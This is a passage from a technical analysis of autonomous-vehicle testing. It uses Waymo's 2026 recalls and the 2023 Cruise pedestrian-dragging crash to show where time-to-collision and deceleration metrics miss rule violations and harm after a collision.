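This scene also has no conflict partner, partly because the tester has not counted the water as one. The usual formulas work if the edge of the water is treated as a stationary object. For a car at 40 mph with the water 100 metres ahead, TTC is 5.6 seconds and the required deceleration is 1.6 m/s². Those values are benign, so a tester filtering by TTC would probably discard the scene even with the flood in the data. A map of drivable space that includes temporary conditions, together with a requirement that the car stay inside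 it, would catch the failure. The test also has to require stopping and give no credit for slowing down, because this car slowed without stopping.

The car had detected the water, so more accurate perception might not have helped. There would have been no missed object to score with the metrics that Kaul and colleagues built around perception errors.

As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. These restrictions depend on accurate forecasts. NHTSA acknowledged the recall but noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and would have to amend its report. SFist (2026) reported that about two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and problems with cars driving into flooded areas.

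### Closed ramps and freeway lanes

The largest group of incidents involves roadworks. One Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones on freeways in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put some mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, says the system may have failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

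The explanation about priorities shows how measures of this kind can mislead a planner as well as a tester. Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s, 45 metres behind a queue moving at 10 m/s. TTC is 3 seconds and the required deceleration is 2.5 m/s². In the closed lane beside it, which is empty, TTC is infinite and the required deceleration is zero. By either measure, changing into the closed lane makes the car safer. The people working further along that lane don't affect the score because they are too far away or out of sight. It is not public whether Waymo's planner uses TTC, but any planner that gives less weight to a closure than to the hazards it can see can make this mistake.

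In Phoenix, the score is low mainly because an empty ramp contains nothing to hit, and a closure sign beside it is not an obstacle. In the Bay Area, the car also created the danger by changing lanes, and cones add the same problem as a chain between two posts. A rule that the car must not enter a lane or ramp closed by signs or cones would catch all of these cases. For planned closures, a developer could also test against the road authority's schedule. PlanT 2.0's failure at simulated roadworks without cones may have a different cause, but it too suggests that testers should vary the signs and cones that mark a closure.

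Waymo's remedy was software that recognized construction zones better, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Every affected car had the software by 29 June. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight more cars drove in closed lanes, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo updated its software again on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes. Within days, three cars entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

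On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes this as the second halt there in a year. After the ban, Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere and filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy and knew of no collisions or injuries from these events.

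### Was a learned component at fault?

Waymo did not mention a neural network or training data in any of the five federal filings. In each one, it left the cause field blank or entered "NR", for "not reported". Any role for a learned component must therefore be inferred from the description of the defect, and that inference is stronger in some cases than in others.

The case for blaming a learned component is strongest for the pole. The perception system misjudged what an object was like, and developers normally train that kind of judgement from data. Even there, an engineer may have set by hand the score below which the car ignores an object. In the school bus case, the new prediction method may well have been learned, but the instruction not to hold up priority vehicles looks deliberate, and the remedy changed which of two goals takes precedence. In the flood case, the car detected the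 water but responded poorly, which a written rule could cause as easily as a trained planner. The roadworks filing suggests problems with both recognition and priorities.

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, the safety researcher Koopman asks Waymo whether the trouble with the fixes is "a surprise downside to the switch to end-to-end machine learning". He does not claim to know. The answer makes little difference to the choice of tests, because TTC beside the bus would have been infinite with either kind of software. It matters more for the remedy, because retraining a network, unlike correcting a written rule, may change its behaviour elsewhere.

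### Found and fixed, with little harm

Waymo can argue that the process worked. The company reports no injuries from the pole, the barriers, the buses or the closed lanes, and the car in the flood was empty. It found the first school bus case through its own field monitoring. It corrected the pole defect across the fleet in about two weeks, which no maker of privately owned cars could do by recalling them to a garage. Human drivers also make such mistakes. In the Austin incident of January 2026, five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus. Waymo says that its cars outperform comparable human drivers and greatly reduce crashes that cause injury. If a test programme built on critical scenarios contributed to that record, the defects it missed may have been an acceptable trade-off.

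The fewer events there are, the less an absence of injuries proves. After n events without an injury, the 95% upper confidence bound on the injury rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n) per event. Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to miles driven without a fatal crash.

| Hazard | Known events | Injury rate per event not excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Pole | 1 | 95% |
| Gates and chains | 16 | 17% |
| School buses, up to the recall | at least 13 | 21% |
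| Flooded road, in the filing | 1 | 95% |
| Closed ramps and lanes, 2026 | at least 24 | 12% |

The true rates are probably far lower than these limits. But the calculation assumes independent events, and five of the Phoenix entries happened on one day and all seven of the Bay Area entries on another. If several cars met the same closure in the same conditions, the 24 entries give a tester less information than the table suggests.

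The 16 collisions with gates and chains were mild, which is direct evidence that such contacts do little harm and supports giving them few tests. But when a car passes a school bus and no child is crossing, the event reveals almost nothing about how bad the outcome would be if one were. The same is true of a car in a closed lane with no workers in its path. Giving these events few tests could be justified only if people were rarely present, and roadworks and school buses have people around them by design. Waymo argues in the school bus filing that the sensors for detecting pedestrians kept working throughout. That is a fair point, but it leaves the car's emergency braking as the only remaining protection.

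The claim that the problems were fixed is the weaker half of the reply. Koopman counted three quick fixes that had failed by June 2026, for buses, floods and construction zones. The closed-lane incidents of October and November came after the software remedy for roadworks. He adds that all three recalls followed prominent news stories, but grants that correlation is not causation. The pole and barrier remedies have a better record so far. One difference may be that a pole is easy to put into a test and a contact is easy to count, whereas closures and floods vary from day to day.

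Rule checks would cost a developer little, because they can run on simulations it already pays for, without displacing any tests of cut-ins or emergency braking. Making sure that the simulated scenes contain stopped buses, deep water and closed lanes is harder. A fleet operator can search its recordings for those things by content, including the many drives on which TTC never fell below ten seconds.

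## The Cruise pedestrian-dragging crash of October 2023

Far more is public about this crash than about any of Waymo's recalls. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a pedestrian crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

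Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause of the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports after redacting parts of Exponent's. Exponent relied on data from Cruise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) advises readers to assume that both reports present the company as favorably as possible. It combines their timelines into one and mostly disputes their interpretation of events rather than the recorded times and speeds.

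Times in the table are measured from the moment the robotaxi first touched the pedestrian. The last two columns are calculated from the reported speeds and distances, with the pedestrian as the conflict partner.

| Moment | Time | Robotaxi's speed | TTC | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She steps into the robotaxi's lane | −7.9 s | 5.5 mph (9 km/h) | infinite | 0 |
| She stops in the Nissan's lane | −4.7 s | 15.0 mph (24 km/h) | infinite | 0 |
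| The Nissan hits her | −2.9 s | 17.6 mph (28 km/h) | infinite | 0 |
| She lands 6.55 m ahead of the robotaxi | −0.78 s | 18.4 mph (30 km/h) | 0.8 s | 5.2 m/s² |
| The robotaxi sends a braking command | −0.25 s | 19.1 mph (31 km/h) | 0.25 s | about 17 m/s² |
| First contact | 0 s | 18.6 mph (30 km/h) | 0 | undefined |
| First stop | 1.78 s | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| The robotaxi drags her | 1.83 to 8.8 s | up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) | undefined | undefined |

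### Before the throw

The light was green for both cars when the woman started to cross against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The robotaxi had already been tracking her for 30 seconds. When she stepped into its lane, it was moving at 5.5 mph and accelerating away from the light, and the reported speeds imply that the crossing was roughly 30 metres ahead. At that speed the robotaxi would have taken about 12 seconds to reach the crossing, and she cleared its lane in 2.6 seconds. They were not on a collision course, so TTC was infinite. The system predicted that she would be out of the way in time and kept accelerating, reaching about 13.5 mph by the time she left the lane.

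Oncoming traffic then stopped the pedestrian in the middle of the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her 1.8 seconds later without braking. TTC between the two would have been about 2 seconds when she stopped, but a tester who calculates TTC only between the ego vehicle and each other road user would miss it. Exponent found that the driving system's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them, but the system, too, checked only for conflicts with its own path.

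Koopman argues that the robotaxi should have slowed down for a pedestrian on the crossing, as California's traffic law requires. This could have made a large difference. If the robotaxi had held 13.5 mph after she left its lane and everything else had happened in the same way, it would have been about 13 metres away when she landed, with a TTC of 2.2 seconds and a required deceleration of 1.4 m/s². As with the Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica, the system chose its speed while the situation still scored as benign. The comparison relies on hindsight, because the light was green and she had already crossed the robotaxi's lane.

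### The throw

The Nissan hit the pedestrian at 21.7 mph and carried her for about 1.7 seconds before she fell off in front of the robotaxi. TTC was then 0.8 seconds, below every threshold in Westhofen's catalogue. Required deceleration was 5.2 m/s², just above the limit in the United Nations rules on lane-keeping systems. A tester who scored the whole scenario by its lowest TTC would have kept it. The Nissan's driver also caused the low TTC, so it would have appeared in a recording however well the robotaxi drove.

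The tester would have needed accurate positions, though. The robotaxi lost track of the woman about two seconds before contact and afterward classified her correctly only some of the time, so a metric calculated from its tracked object list might have missed the throw. A library that also weights scenarios by frequency, as Feng and colleagues do, might have left this one out as too rare.

In principle, the robotaxi could still have stopped in time. Braking at the dry-road limit of 7.8 m/s², it needed 4.3 metres to stop. That left 2.2 metres, or about a quarter of a second, for the system to decide and the brakes to respond. Exponent calculated that the system had to request braking at the moment the pedestrian landed to avoid contact completely. That calculation allows for the delay in the brakes but leaves no time for the system to decide. The system sent its first braking command half a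 second after she landed, and the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too, because people take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) acknowledges that a real system may need some time to react but argues that braking even slightly earlier would probably have reduced the harm. A test programme built on criticality scores is well suited to finding this kind of delay.

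### After first contact

The robotaxi's left front wheel ran over the woman 0.23 seconds after contact. The car stopped at 1.78 seconds, stayed still for about a twentieth of a second, and then started moving again to get out of the traffic lane.

While the car stood still, the gap and the closing speed between it and the pedestrian were both zero, so time to collision (TTC) was undefined. TTC was also undefined while the car dragged her, because she was moving with it. Some programs would instead return an infinite TTC, the safest possible score, even though she was trapped under the car. A collision flag would not change either, because it was already set at first contact. A run scored only on these two measures would get the same result whether the car stayed stopped or drove on.

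As a separate scenario, the pullover would have looked uninteresting to a tester because it starts with a stationary car and no tracked person in the way. But a tester who selected the crash for its extreme TTC could have tested the pullover in the same run by continuing the simulation for another nine seconds and scoring that part. The crash therefore shows a limit in what testers measure, and for how long, more than a mistake in how they choose scenarios.

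The robotaxi never recognised that someone was underneath it. Her body resisted its motion, which triggered the traction control at 3.8 seconds. At 5.8 seconds, the system detected that the left rear wheel was rotating differently from the others, treated this as a malfunction and began to stop. Quinn Emanuel reported that Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, is said to have told colleagues that the software could have kept the car moving for as much as 100 feet, or a whole block, while it searched for somewhere safe to stop. The car could therefore have dragged her five times as far.

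### How much of the failure was machine-learned?

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman thinks this shows the need to consider functional insufficiencies, the inadequate designs that ISO 21448 addresses. Some of the inadequate parts may have been learned, but the evidence for this varies by part.

Exponent concluded that the root cause of the pullover was the system mistaking a frontal impact for a side impact. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose its response to a collision based on factors such as the other road users involved, the location of the impact and its perceived severity. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the supposed side impact triggered a milder response, pulling over to the outermost lane.

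The software located the impact using the object's position just beforehand. At that moment the woman was so close to the robotaxi, and so low, that its lidar sensors could detect only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The resulting track put her beside the car. Exponent describes the collision detector as applying a dynamic threshold to several streams of data, which does not suggest a trained model. Learned detectors may have contributed to the bad track, but a person mostly hidden from the sensors would be a problem for hand-written rules too.

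The intermittent classification of the pedestrian looks more like a typical failure of a learned component, but Exponent found that it did not contribute to the pullover, because the collision software treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. Perfect classification would have produced the same response if the impact location had still been wrong.

A side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view from the collision until the car's final stop. The system briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. Koopman infers that the developers had apparently not trained it on images of legs protruding from under the car, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Such an image would fit Schmidt and colleagues' definition of a corner case.

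Exponent explicitly describes only the prediction model as deep learning. That model correctly predicted that the woman would leave the robotaxi's lane, and the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan indicated a collision. The system failed to use this information when planning the robotaxi's path. Exponent lists the system's failure to anticipate that she might re-enter the lane as a contributing factor, but this does not show that training caused the failure. According to Koopman, the software apparently had no way to represent a collision between two other road users.

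Exponent also found that the map had the wrong label for the edge of the outermost lane. Because of this error, the software kept looking for a place to stop, even though the robotaxi was already in that lane and the rules allowed it to stop there. Cruise calls the error a contributing factor but not a leading cause. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes it as an error about where the car was, which sounds like a failure of localisation. But a wrong label is an error in the map data, and Exponent does not link it to a trained model.

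Finally, people at Cruise had decided that the car should pull over after some collisions. Koopman suggests they may have been responding to criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic. A car stopped in a traffic lane can cause crashes and delay ambulances. But a rule to stay still after hitting anything other than a vehicle, until a remote agent had checked, would have prevented the dragging despite the wrong impact location, the map error and the failure to track the pedestrian's legs. Remote staff connected within about five seconds, when the car was already moving. They can make mistakes too, as the remote agent did with the school bus in Austin, but here they would at least have had video and sound from the collision.

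The crash is therefore weak evidence about learned components. The system may have missed the pedestrian's legs because of a gap in its training data, but it moved after the supposed side impact because it was designed to.

### Severe harm at low speed

The severity defence holds that low-scoring failures deserve few tests because they mostly do little harm, and it often treats speed as a guide to harm. The Cruise car never exceeded 7.7 mph during the pullover. Westhofen and colleagues quote a fatality model for two-vehicle collisions in which a change of speed (delta-v) of that size is fatal about once in 7,000 cases. Even that small risk would not count towards the score for the dragging, because delta-v describes the shock of an impact and the woman was already moving with the car. Dragging injures a person through friction and crushing, and the harm can increase with distance.

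Nobody has published a breakdown of her injuries by phase, so it is uncertain how much of the harm came from the pullover. Before the dragging began, the Nissan had hit her at 21.7 mph, and the robotaxi had hit her at 18.6 mph and run over her. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the pullover increased the risk of further injury and may have caused some. Koopman has no doubt that it made her injuries much worse. A contractor at the scene reported blood and pieces of skin on the road two to three car lengths from where the robotaxi finally stopped, which is good evidence that a slow manoeuvre can do serious harm.

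A large fleet could have several crashes like this one, although a defender of the argument could call it a very unusual event. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise identified 1,113 reports involving a conflict with a pedestrian, of which five involved a collision and three an injury. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that this defect could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare for a single car, but over the 271 million miles that Waymo's robotaxis had driven by June 2026, the same rate would produce between 3 and 27 such collisions.

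Much of the severity defence still holds after the crash. The 97 Smart Summon crashes without an injury are still good evidence that slow contacts with gates and bollards usually do little harm. But a tester who uses the defence cannot assume that low speed limits the harm to a person who may end up under the car. The tester also has to consider what the vehicle might touch and whether it would keep moving afterwards.

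### What a test would have needed

A test of the pullover can start with a person lying on the ground in front of the car or already underneath it, without reproducing the throw. The simulated sensors would need realistic blind areas close to the car. A full run would also need the person's body to move realistically when a wheel touches it, which is difficult because simulators are least reliable after a collision.

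Scoring would then have to continue after contact. One simple measure is the distance the car travels after it first stops:

D = ∫ v(t) dt, from the first stop to the end of the run,

where v(t) is the car's speed. After contact with a person, D should be zero until someone has confirmed that it is safe to move. In San Francisco it was about 6 metres. The measure needs no gap, closing speed or estimate of severity, and it works even if the driving system has lost track of the person. A car that never stops after the contact should fail outright.

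Engineers can also test the decision without simulating a body. They can give the collision software a frontal impact together with a false track that puts the object beside the car, then check whether the car stays still. They can repeat the test with a mislabelled lane edge.

Simulating what the car does after a contact would take few tests away from other critical scenarios, because only runs with a contact need to continue. If 100 runs out of 10,000 involve a contact, continuing each for another 30 seconds adds 50 minutes of simulated driving.

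After the crash, Cruise studied the problem by searching its past driving data and running extensive simulations of comparable circumstances, which took about three weeks. It then recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said that, with the update, the robotaxi would have stayed stationary on 2 October. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because Cruise had not told officials about the pullover.

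People at Cruise thought no one could reasonably have expected the crash. Vogt reportedly called it an "edge case", and Koopman notes that staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing it. Koopman considers it "quite foreseeable" that a car will hit a pedestrian and throw them into another lane.

This disagreement is mainly about the throw, which matters less for the pullover. Cruise's engineers had already written rules for what the car should do after hitting a pedestrian, so they expected such collisions. A person can end up under a car after an ordinary frontal collision, so the engineers could have tested what the car did next without anticipating that another vehicle would throw a pedestrian into its path.
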